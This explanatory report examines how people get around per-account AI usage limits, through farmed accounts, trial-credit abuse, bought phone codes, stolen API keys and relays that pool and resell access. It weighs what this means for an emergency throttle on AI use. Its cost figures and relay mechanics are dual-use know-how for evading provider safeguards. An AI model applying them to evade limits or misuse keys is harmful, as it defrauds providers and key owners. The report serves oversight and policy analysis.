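# How users get around per-account AI usage limits, and what that means for an emergency throttle

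## What usage limits count, and why an account is not a person

A usage limit caps how much a customer can use an AI model in a given time. Companies that sell access to models set these limits to share out computing capacity, control spending and curb abuse, and some also refuse users from certain countries. Researchers have proposed that in an emergency, a provider could also lower the limits to slow the use of AI without switching it off. How well that would work depends on who is behind each account, because the limits count use per account, and one person or firm can hold several accounts or share one with many others.

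### Accounts, keys and tokens

People reach a commercial model through an app or website, and programs reach it through an application programming interface (API). Either way, the model runs on servers the provider controls, and the customer never holds a copy. Each request carries proof of which account it belongs to. The servers check the account's remaining allowance, then run or refuse the request. For API requests, they also return a record of what the request used. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, Ansari (2026) found such records at all four vendors compared (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon).

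An *account* is the customer record to which a provider attaches limits, payment and bans. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, call their API customers' accounts "organizations". An *API key* is a secret string that lets software send requests charged to an account. A *token* is the unit of text, about four characters of English, in which providers count and price AI use. They count the tokens in both the text sent to the model and the text it produces, including any reasoning before its answer.

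A *per-account limit* caps the requests or tokens that one account may use in a given time. Metered APIs, which charge by use, publish these limits. On Anthropic's *Rate limits* page, the lowest standard tier for the model Claude Fable 5.2 allows 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute, and the highest allows 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens. Monthly spending caps run from $500 to $200,000, and larger customers negotiate their own terms. New customers may start below these limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

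These numbers measure use only roughly, even for a single honest customer. Text the servers have stored from earlier requests does not count towards the input limit, so an account with a ceiling of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if four-fifths of them are already stored. Extra keys do not raise a customer's limit. Anthropic lets an organization divide itself into workspaces with their own limits, but the ceiling for the whole organization still applies, although a second organization would have its own ceiling.

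A subscription instead charges a flat monthly price for an allowance that renews every few hours or every week. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a $100-a-month plan with three limits: one for every five hours, one for the week across all models, and a separate weekly one for the Fable models. Anthropic describes the allowance as five times that of the cheaper Pro plan and gives no figure in tokens. How long it lasts depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the features in use. Anthropic also reserves the right to change these limits to manage capacity. OpenAI changed its own limits in August 2026, when it restored a five-hour limit on two products for Plus subscribers after several weeks with only a weekly limit, as 9to5Mac reported in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

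Neither kind of allowance belongs to a person. OpenAI defines its API limits for organizations and for projects within them, and says they are "not user level". OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that one person may belong to several organizations, each with its own billing and tier. Holding more than one allowance can therefore be ordinary. One allowance may also cover many people, because an organization may be a firm whose app serves a large public. OpenAI advises such firms to set usage limits for their individual users. Someone in a supported country needs only an email address to open a free Claude account.

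### Slowing AI use in an emergency

An *emergency throttle* is a temporary, deliberate cut in how much people and programs may use AI models, short of switching the models off. In an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommended that developers prepare restrictions for models that prove dangerous after release. These included caps on how often anyone can call the model, because fewer outputs per hour would limit the scale of some harms, such as mass-produced misinformation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses a different emergency, in which many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them. It proposes a circuit breaker, modelled on the trading halts of stock exchanges, that slows activity, gives people time to investigate and then lets activity resume. Its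 examples include rate limiters on automated decisions within an organization and emergency controls on the allocation of computing within a country. Ansari points out that customer quotas could already serve as such a control, since changing a quota changes how much computing customers can use and requires no new infrastructure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may also need the capacity for a rapid shutdown.

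*Leakage* is the share of an intended cut in use that does not happen because users find a way around it. It depends partly on the form the cut takes.

### Three forms of a cut

The provider can lower the limit on each account. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Automated agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical. People then use some of them in a campaign to destabilise a small country and to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except customers on a prepared list, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the limit again some months later, after identifying the people responsible.

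A provider can also set a *total cap*, a limit on the computing it serves to all users combined. O'Brien and colleagues list both kinds of limit under one heading, but the practical difference between them is large. The OpenAI API distinguishes them, returning error 429 when software exceeds its account's limit and error 503 when the model itself is overloaded. A customer can receive error 503 with most of an allowance still unused. An emergency cap would deliberately create this second situation.

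The bluntest form of limit is to withdraw a named model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had a list of accounts but could not sort the people using them by nationality, so the only restriction it could apply with confidence was one that didn't depend on who they were. It withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order.

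A lower per-account limit is the form of throttle that depends on counting users correctly. If a provider has N accounts and each may use at most L, total use cannot exceed N × L. With 1,000 accounts and a limit of 100 units a day, the ceiling is 100,000 units a day. Halving the limit lowers the ceiling to 50,000. But if every customer then opens a second account, the ceiling is 2,000 × 50, or 100,000 again, even though no account exceeds the new limit.

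Far fewer new accounts would have the same effect, because most customers never reach their limit. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 customers use 10 units a day and the other 100 use their full 100, for a total of 19,000 units. Halving the limit doesn't affect the light users but takes 50 units from each heavy user, so total use falls by about a quarter, to 14,000. The 100 heavy users can undo this reduction with one extra account each. If 40 of them do so, 2,000 of the 5,000 units come back, and leakage is 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but wherever a small group accounts for much of the use, the customers the cut is meant to restrain are the ones with a reason to get around it.

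A total cap does not depend on the number of accounts. A provider that decides to serve 14,000 units a day serves 14,000, whether 1,000 accounts or 10,000 are asking. Extra accounts can still affect who gets served, since a customer with ten accounts may hold ten places in the queue. The provider also needs to know who is using an account if it wants to make exceptions. A hospital can keep its access only if the provider knows which account is the hospital's and can trust that nobody else is using it. In a second scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers exempting its approved customers from a shutdown but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

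Withdrawing a model sets its per-account limit, L, to zero, so opening more accounts doesn't give users any access to it. They can still switch to a different model. When Anthropic contested the June order, it argued that other public models offered comparable capability.

Governments have few laws written specifically for ordering any of these cuts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. The June order was an export-control measure.

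### The Sybil problem

The weakness in N × L is an instance of an older problem in computer security. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper by John Douceur, considers networks in which many computers share work and keep copies of one another's data. Keeping five copies is safe only if they are on five different machines. Douceur distinguished the *entity*, the actual machine or person, from the *identity*, the name it presents to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

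Douceur claims that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A system without one can test newcomers directly by making each use up a resource, for instance by solving a computing puzzle within a time limit. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it as ρ identities at once. Unless the system tests everyone at the same time, the attacker can also reuse those resources to pass as any number of further identities, one after another.

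The system might instead admit any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. Then q colluding members can admit as many invented identities as they like. Even a single attacker with few resources can exploit honest members who do not coordinate when they check newcomers, by dividing them into groups of q and presenting a different identity to each group. With 1,000 honest members and q set at 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

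An AI provider has one advantage over Douceur's networks, because it is a central body that issues every account itself. But it can issue an account without knowing who asked for it, so at sign-up it is dealing with a stranger, much as Douceur's machines are. A subscription fee is a kind of resource test, so a buyer with a hundred times the budget of an ordinary subscriber can hold a hundred subscriptions. Checks based on an email address or a payment card rely on the authority of the company that issued it. Douceur warned against relying on another body's authority without noticing it, because a change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons can undo it. His example was a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, when a proposed privacy feature was about to loosen the central allocation of those addresses.

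The result concerns what is possible and does not measure how hard or expensive evasion is. A provider can make a throttle work without perfect knowledge of its customers if getting another account takes an evader more money or trouble than the extra allowance is worth. Whether it does has to be measured. Ansari lists Sybil queries, which are spread over many identities, among the threats from users. Of twelve combinations of an adversary's role and resources, Ansari judges rate limiting adequate against two, partly effective against four, and not applicable to the other six.

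A trusted authority would in principle remove the problem by ensuring that each entity receives exactly one identity, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for this. In practice it takes a manual or in-person process, which may be slow and costly, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Credentials tied to government-issued numbers would easily control Sybil attacks, according to earlier work that *Clear Human Web* (2026) summarises, but it is hard to establish one body that users everywhere trust, and demands for sensitive information drive users away.

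### Ways around a limit

Users get past limits in four ways. The simplest is to hold many accounts and use the allowance of each. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe suspected this kind of abuse in 7.4 percent of the customer sign-ups it analysed at AI companies. Several people can also share one subscription or key, which adds no accounts but uses allowance that a single holder would have left idle. Others buy from resellers, many of which run relays, servers that pass customers' requests to a provider through pooled accounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes unofficial sellers with no verifiable company registration. Finally, a user can spread requests over several providers, as businesses already do routinely. At the financial-services company in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), staff can change the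 vendor behind a model in one central gateway without changing the applications that use it. Spreading requests also gets around a total cap or a withdrawal, unless the other providers make the same cut.

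## How accounts and keys are obtained in bulk

*Account farming* means creating or buying accounts in bulk to collect their separate allowances. Some farmers use the allowances themselves, and others sell the accounts to relay operators. Each farmed account adds one to N in the ceiling N × L. Relay operators also buy unused allowance from real customers, and thieves steal API keys from paying customers. Both practices raise total use without adding accounts.

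### Free trial credit

Providers give new customers some free use so they can try a product before paying. Qian reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that suppliers of Chinese relays register API accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 credit. Qian's evidence comes partly from informal conversations.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing and sell access to AI models, give new customers more free credit. In July 2025, Amazon's cloud business began giving new customers $100 in credit at sign-up. They can earn another $100 by trying services such as Bedrock, through which Amazon sells models from several developers (AWS, 2025). Microsoft's cloud gives $200 for 30 days and Google's gives $300 for 90 days, according to InfoQ (2025).

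The main limit on volume is that each customer can get only one credit. Under the program's terms, AWS (2025) allows credit on only one account, closes free accounts after six months or when the credit runs out, and reserves the right to charge standard rates to anyone it finds ineligible. To enforce the one-credit rule, AWS has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same person, which is the Sybil problem again.

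Okta, an identity and login company, investigated a reseller that openly advertised how it used these credits. The reseller said it added Amazon accounts with the $100 credit to its pool and charged customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token for Claude models. At those prices, a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta thinks the Amazon accounts probably came from fraudulent registrations, but the evidence is mostly the reseller's own advertising.

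Okta also logged more than 105,000 attempts to sign up with a company that offers free trials of an AI video service. The attempts came from 251 IP addresses, about 420 per address, and Okta judged that bots were probably behind them. Many of the IP addresses were on networks in Lebanon, Indonesia and Thailand, and many of the email addresses were disposable. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, gives the period as one month. Okta's longer technical report dates the start to June 2023, three years earlier, which looks like a misprint.

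Okta did not report how many of these attempts succeeded. It also has an interest in the problem, since it recommends its own products as the remedy. Advertised prices are even weaker evidence. One seller offered Okta's researchers a ready-made account at the video company for $40, but the offer was a scam.

Stripe also sells an abuse filter, and its estimates of the problem vary. Emily Glassberg Sands, its head of data and AI, gave Every a figure of about 7 percent of sign-ups, close to the one already mentioned. Bakouch writes in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that more than one in six are linked to multi-account abuse. Elsewhere Stripe describes the one in six as registrations by bad actors it already knows, who could include people with a history of other fraud. The two figures may therefore measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that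 abuse has doubled.

Stripe's growth figures also differ, but all show an increase. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that abusive trials across Stripe's network rose 6.2-fold between November 2025 and February 2026. Sands described a fourfold rise over six months. According to Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*, Stripe has also said that such abuse more than doubled in six months. Some of the rise could come from better detection. In one month, Stripe blocked 3.3 million risky sign-ups for eight fast-growing AI businesses, an average of more than 400,000 each. That figure reflects how hard people try to get accounts, but gives little indication of how many they obtain.

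Trial abuse can be expensive for the provider. Stripe estimates that blocking 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses saved $4.4 million in computing costs, or $8 a trial. At another company, Sands said, each trial cost $25 and only 4 percent of users went on to pay, so the company spent $625 on trials for every paying customer. Stripe concluded that the vast majority of those who didn't pay had never intended to.

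Some free use does not require an account. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026), Lenhard, a software engineer who dealt with constant abuse at an AI gateway, describes how abusers moved from the gateway's free credits to its customer-support chatbot. Abusers can get model access through any such chatbot if its owner doesn't restrict what it answers. Account pools also include accounts at consumer apps built on the large developers' models, so a developer may be supplying an account farmer who is not its customer.

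### Phone codes

Someone who wants many trial accounts may need many phone numbers, because many online platforms text new users a code to check that a person is opening the account. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers, receive the codes and sell them, so the buyer doesn't need a phone.

AI providers don't require phone verification from everyone. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a customer must verify a phone number to create a first API key but not to create later ones. OpenAI may also ask for a number when someone opens Codex, its coding agent, in the ChatGPT desktop app. ChatGPT itself generally doesn't require one. OpenAI doesn't accept landlines or internet-based numbers, which it associates with more fraud.

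The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which collects prices from several of the largest sellers every day. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 the average verification code cost $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one. Australian codes cost $3.24 and Japanese codes $4.93, which the researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

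The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists 546 platforms, including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud. The country averages cover all platforms together, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a code for an AI account. Prices vary by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

A cheap code may also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21 percent of the time, and codes from another worked more than 90 percent of the time. If buyers also pay for failed codes, a $0.26 code that works 21 percent of the time costs about $1.24 per account. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms now recognise and block them, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

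But a farmer can pay less than the price of one code per account by verifying several accounts with the same phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the saving in *Identity Amortization*. Suppose a SIM card costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account also needs c for things that can't be shared, such as an email address. If the farmer uses the card to verify all m accounts, each one costs K/m + c.

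Maleki and colleagues took their prices from a study of Google accounts in 2013 and 2014, when a code cost 14 cents, a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and the other costs of each account came to about half a cent. An account verified with its own code cost 14.6 cents, while accounts that shared a SIM card five ways cost between 3.4 and 9 cents each. A provider that assumed one number per account would therefore have overestimated the farmer's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts then sold for 8.5 cents, which is consistent with farmers using one number for several accounts. When Maleki and colleagues used the Cambridge averages for US and British codes but kept the other old prices, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3.

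A provider can remove this saving by capping the number of accounts per phone number. At the old prices, this would have required a cap of three accounts if SIM cards were expensive and one if they were cheap. A cap doesn't affect honest customers who want one account, whereas a rise in the price of codes affects honest customers who buy them while farmers go on using SIM cards. But one provider's cap doesn't stop a seller from using the same card on other platforms. Anton Dek, who co-leads the Cambridge project, says that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers can recover its cost from the popular ones and sell codes for the rest cheaply.

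A country's rules can raise the price of phone numbers, but only its own. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling those of other countries. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to ban SIM farms. If a provider accepts numbers from many countries, its protection is therefore limited by the price of the cheapest ones.

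### Start-up and education credits

Start-ups can get far larger credits. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000, the equivalent of 3,500 of Amazon's $100 sign-up credits, and Anthropic offers start-ups between $25,000 and $100,000. Start-ups have to apply, so how much a farmer can collect depends on how carefully reviewers check the applications, and most of the farmer's effort goes into producing a convincing company.

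The evidence that resellers obtain these credits is limited. A second reseller that Okta investigated, which had fewer than 1,000 users, attributed its low prices to start-up credit. A sample response in its documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but Okta did not find one when it tested the service. Okta still reported apparent abuse of start-up credits to Amazon and Google.

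Qian also lists corporate and educational discounts among the relays' sources. The reseller earns the difference between the discounted rate and what its customers pay. The discount limits the profit on each token, and the number of qualifying firms and schools limits the supply. Neither Qian nor Okta estimates how much use comes from this source.

### Stolen cards and reversed payments

Payment fraud lets a farmer use a paid account without paying for it. Qian reports that accounts opened with stolen cards can enter a relay's pool at effectively no cost to the operator, but Qian could not establish what share of the supply they make up. Lenhard describes merchants who sell virtual cards designed to pass American and European billing checks, and others who sell accounts registered in bulk.

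Other farmers start with a valid payment. Some use prepaid cards with a fixed balance, so the provider can't collect more than the card holds. Others pay normally, use the service and then ask the bank to reverse the charge. A third group takes advantage of billing in arrears, where the provider pays to run the model before it collects from the customer. Sands said some customers use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing in a month, a day or even an hour, and then fail to pay.

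The volume obtained this way depends on how much a provider lets a new customer use before collecting payment. Low starting limits, such as those Anthropic may set for new API customers, reduce the loss on each account. A provider can also demand payment in advance, although the customer may still try to reverse it. Refusing every virtual card would be simpler but would turn away many honest buyers, since about 15 percent of legitimate card payments to AI companies on Stripe come from virtual cards.

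### Unused allowance from real customers

According to Qian, relay operators also buy unused quota from paying subscribers and divide single subscriptions among several users. The provider has already been paid a flat price for this quota. These accounts are harder to recognise as part of a pool because they have real holders and real payment histories. The supply depends on how many subscribers are willing to sell and how much of their five-hour and weekly limits they leave unused.

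Nobody has measured this trade, but the potential supply is large compared with the usage a throttle removes. In the earlier invented example, the 900 light users each had 40 units a day to spare after the cut, or 36,000 in total, while the heavy users had lost 5,000. If one in seven light users sold all their spare units, the heavy users could buy back everything they had lost without anyone opening a new account.

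### Stolen and leaked keys

An API key works for anyone who has it, and many programmers publish theirs by accident when they upload code containing the key to GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitGuardian scans public code for such leaks. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked keys and other secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024, and 28.65 million leaked secrets of all kinds.

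Most of the AI-related secrets would not give a thief direct use of a leading model. Secrets for supporting tools, such as those that store and retrieve data for AI applications, were five times more likely to leak than those for core services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SC Media. Leaks of OpenRouter keys grew fastest, rising 48-fold in a year. OpenRouter is an *aggregator*, a service that openly offers many providers' models through one account, so each working key can reach many models.

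Thieves also use malware to copy keys and login sessions from people's computers. A valid session lets a thief into an account without the password. In August 2026, someone posted data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries on a messaging channel. Okta examined the data, and Kirk, who works in its threat research team, reports that it contained thousands of valid login sessions for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys.

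The security company Sysdig documented the early trade in stolen access, which it calls "LLMjacking". Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers using stolen credentials on Amazon's Bedrock in mid-2024. The company's researchers detected more than 85,000 requests, including 61,000 within three hours on July 11. Sysdig had earlier calculated that an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, and raised this to more than $100,000 for the most expensive Claude model of the time. Both figures are estimates of possible charges, not actual bills.

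Some of the attackers wanted free use for themselves, and others sold access to people who had been banned by providers or lived in sanctioned countries. One user was a student at a Russian university who needed help with a project about chatbots. Sysdig believes the student's requests went through a bot outside Russia, which had the stolen credentials.

Microsoft brought the best-known legal case, against a group it calls Storm-2139. In July 2024 it discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to produce illicit content, and in December it sued ten people, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, and it accused the group of using them to run a service for others. In February 2025 it named four members of the group, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes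 LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025).

The four were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* summarises allegations that the service's output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft also alleges in the amended complaint that one defendant ran a relay with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so the same method seems to have worked against more than one provider.

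By early 2026 the trade had become more organised. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers searched the internet for exposed AI services, tested what each could do and sold access through a marketplace. Buyers no longer needed any technical skill. Kirk reports that a software architect received a $25,000 bill in April 2026 for AI use he had not authorised, and that one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud.

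The thief pays little or nothing for a leaked key and can use it up to the victim's rate limit and spending cap until someone notices and cancels it. An emergency throttle would reduce the thief's limit to the same level as the owner's. However, a key stolen from a customer the provider had exempted, such as a hospital, would keep its full allowance.

### When farming pays

Farming is profitable as long as an account's allowance can be resold for more than the account costs to make. A $5 credit resold at a tenth of the official price brings in 50 cents, about the typical price of one phone code according to the Cambridge researchers. A $100 credit resold at the same rate brings in $10, twenty times the price of the code. The same phone check can therefore make small credits barely worth farming while having almost no effect on the farming of large ones.

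Account farmers thus profit from generous free tiers. Lin and Wang found that AI start-ups offering free trials, open sign-up and direct API access faced ten times as much attempted abuse as AI companies that sell to large businesses. Some companies have stopped offering trials, but this slows their growth, because free computing has replaced much of the advertising that used to attract customers. In an emergency, a provider could suspend credits for new accounts without affecting existing customers. That would remove the free supply, but people could still farm paid accounts, and doing so would become more profitable as the throttle made usage allowance scarce.

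## How relays pool accounts and share them out

A relay pools farmed, borrowed and stolen accounts and sells access to ordinary developers, who never log in to the accounts themselves. In China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models, developers call such a service a "transfer station".

### One request, step by step

The customer first opens an account with the relay and adds credit. Qian reports that Chinese customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a foreign payment card or a connection that hides their location. The relay then issues the customer a key that works only with that relay.

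The customer's software then sends its requests to the relay instead of the provider. Each request contains the customer's text, settings and choice of model. The relay checks the customer's credit and picks a key from its *account pool*, a set of accounts or keys that an operator manages together as one large allowance. It forwards the request under that key, and the provider treats it as an ordinary request from that account. The provider returns the answer with a count of the tokens used. The relay passes the answer on and deducts credit. According to Lenhard, it deducts the usage times a multiplier that the operator sets. The pool's software also tracks each account's rate limit and switches accounts when the provider flags one.

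Encryption protects the request on its way to the relay and again on its way to the provider, but the relay decrypts it in between. The relay can therefore read the text, change it or send it to a different model, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers*.

The provider sees the pooled account, the relay's internet address and the text of the request, but not who sent it, where that person is or how many people share the account. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic, and none gave each customer a separate provider key by default. When two test customers shared a key, the provider treated them as one, so text that the first had sent counted as already stored when the second sent it. An operator who wanted to keep customers apart could do so only on a small scale, because Anthropic allows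 an organization at most 100 workspaces.

Only the relay's operator knows how many customers it has. The operator can limit each customer's usage, but the provider doesn't set or see those limits. A pool of 200 accounts looks like 200 customers to the provider, whether 20 people or 20,000 are using it.

Pooling also wastes some of the allowance. Qian notes that relays which change accounts often lose the benefit of stored text, because each new account has to process the whole conversation again. Stored text doesn't count toward the input limit on Anthropic's API. If four-fifths of the input would otherwise have been stored, a pool that keeps moving customers between accounts could need up to five times as many accounts to do the same work.

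### Who supplies whom

Qian and Lenhard describe a supply chain in which most participants deal only with their immediate neighbours. Merchants at the top sell bulk-registered accounts, phone codes and payment cards. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts behind a single connection that relays can use. The relays add a Chinese-language website, billing, invoices and customer support, and compete on price. Some of their customers are resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on shopping sites. The final users include individual developers, start-ups and larger software firms.

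Lenhard and Qian describe the same layers. Lenhard adds that many operators run both a pool and a relay, while Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Neither source is a survey of the market, and Lenhard drew largely on a Chinese forum where operators discuss their methods.

This division of labour makes users hard to trace. A request may pass through a reseller, a relay and then a pool before it reaches the provider. If the provider identified the pool operator, that operator might be able to name the relay but not the person who wrote the request.

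Removing one operator leaves the rest of the chain intact. When a provider bans an account, the pool operator moves its traffic to other accounts. When a relay closes, its customers can switch to a competitor by changing an address and a key in their software, and the pool operator can supply another relay. If a pool operator disappears, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the relays still have customers. Qian thinks a new relay can be running within hours of a ban. Closures are common anyway, and four of the 17 services that *Real Money, Fake Models* identified had shut down by the time the study was written up. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so an operator who closes one service has little reputation to lose by starting another.

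Unlike a ban, an emergency throttle lowers the allowance of every account in every pool at once. An operator can't escape it by moving traffic to accounts it already holds, and has to find new ones. Providers can change limits without any action by their customers. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* describes a 50 percent increase in its coding agent's weekly limits that the company applied automatically to all Pro, Max and Team plans, and a reduction could work the same way.

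Relays run on legitimate software. Almost every relay that Lenhard examined used one of two open-source gateways, and 11 of the 17 services in *Real Money, Fake Models* used systems of this kind, mainly the same two. Many firms install these programs to put their own accounts behind one connection, give each team a quota and track spending. In Lenhard's view, a relay becomes illegitimate when it loads the gateway with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and resells the access against the provider's terms. A provider that blocked all traffic from these programs would also block firms that use them properly.

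### Splitting a subscription

Providers price flat-rate subscriptions on the assumption that most buyers will use much less than the plan allows, so light users cover the cost of heavy ones. Relay operators exploit the gap between a subscription's price and what the same usage would cost through a metered API. Qian describes operators who divide one $200 Claude plan among several customers and give each an hourly token quota.

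The value of a subscriber's usage can far exceed the price of the plan. In July 2025, Anthropic wrote that one user had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", in a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $200 monthly plan allows use that would cost $2,000 at API prices, and that ten light users each need $150 worth a month. If each bought a plan, the provider would collect $2,000 for $1,500 worth of use. If a relay instead buys one plan and charges each user $30, it collects $300, pays $200 for the plan and keeps $100. Each user pays a fifth of the API price, and the provider collects only $200 for the same amount of use.

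If the provider responded to an emergency by cutting the plan's allowance to a tenth, or $200 worth a month, a light user with a separate plan could still use the usual $150 worth. The ten who share one plan would get only $20 worth each, 87 percent less than the $150 worth they used before.

To restore full service, the relay would need eight plans, which cost $1,600. The ten users would pay $1,500 at API prices, so sharing no longer saves them money. The plan's allowance used to be worth ten times its price, and cutting it to a tenth removes that advantage. Some relays could continue anyway. Customers in a country the provider refuses to serve might pay $160 each because they cannot buy from the provider directly, and a relay with stolen accounts doesn't pay for its plans at all.

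A deep cut also reduces the unused allowance that real subscribers can sell. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, the light users still had 40 units a day each to spare after the limit was halved. If the limit fell to a tenth of its original level, or 10 units, they would need all of it themselves. Sharing can therefore undo much of a shallow cut but little of a deep one, unless operators also obtain new accounts.

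### Anthropic's weekly limits

Account sharing was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for adding weekly limits to its subscriptions in August 2025. Until then, the main limit reset every five hours. In an email to subscribers, which the forum user tankenmate posted in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs* (2025), Anthropic cited "policy violations like account sharing and reselling access", as well as customers who ran Claude in the background around the clock. It said these practices were affecting capacity for everyone, but did not say how much of the problem came from sharing. It expected the new limits to affect less than 5 percent of users.

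A weekly limit restricts sharing more than a five-hour limit does. A week contains more than 33 five-hour periods. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, can use about ten of them, but a group whose members work at different times can use nearly all. A weekly limit caps the group's total use no matter when its members work.

The 2025 limits were still high enough for several people to share an account. VentureBeat reported that most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4. A week has only 168 hours, so this was enough for several sessions at once. The limit on the more powerful Opus 4 was much tighter, at 24 to 40 hours, or roughly one person's working week.

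Anthropic renamed the $200 plan Ultra in October 2026. Its weekly allowance is ten times that of the cheaper Pro plan, according to Anthropic's price list, so a relay could still divide it into ten shares, each the size of a Pro subscription. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that verified accounts no longer have a five-hour limit, while newer ones may keep it for a time. According to 林's *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026), Anthropic verifies accounts automatically to prevent fraud and abuse, using account and payment records among other factors. A newly farmed account that still has the limit is less useful to a pool at busy times, but an account rented from a genuine subscriber may already be verified.

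In January 2026, Anthropic also began blocking subscription logins in other companies' software, which locked out some developers who paid $100 to $200 a month. PiunikaWeb (2026) concluded that the company was enforcing its rules against real abuse, including token reselling. Anthropic later told subscribers that they would pay separately for usage through some outside tools, according to TechFinitive's *Claude token fees end the era of all-you-can-eat AI*.

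Honest customers also make the flat price harder to sustain. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, has signalled that the plans no longer match how people use Claude. If ordinary subscribers run agents for hours at a time, fewer light users are left to cover the cost of the heavy ones. The provider then has to raise prices or shrink allowances, and either would reduce what a relay can earn by splitting a plan.

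### Answering with a different model

Chinese developers describe the relay business as "one fish, three meals", according to Qian. Relays profit from selling cheap access, from delivering less than the customer paid for, and from the customer's data.

In *model substitution*, a relay charges for an expensive model, answers with a cheaper one and keeps the difference. The customer sees only the answer and a model name, which the relay can set to anything.

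*Real Money, Fake Models*, by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and the University of Waterloo in Canada, looked for substitution between September and December 2025. The team identified 17 services by searching the code behind research papers for their addresses, and audited three of them in depth. It did not extend its findings about the models to the other 14. Qian repeats a common but mistaken summary that the team audited all 17.

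The researchers tested eight models at each of the three services. They sent each of the 24 endpoints questions designed to bring out differences between models, then compared the answers with a database of known models. At 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. When the researchers tried the method on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly failed 3 percent of those serving the advertised model and passed 5 percent of those serving a different one, error rates too low to explain 11 failures.

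Only some of the failures pointed to a cheaper model. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). But at four of the 11 endpoints, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer. The test also cannot prove which model was running. The supposed GLM-4-9B endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, and the researchers would have expected a much larger gap from such a small model.

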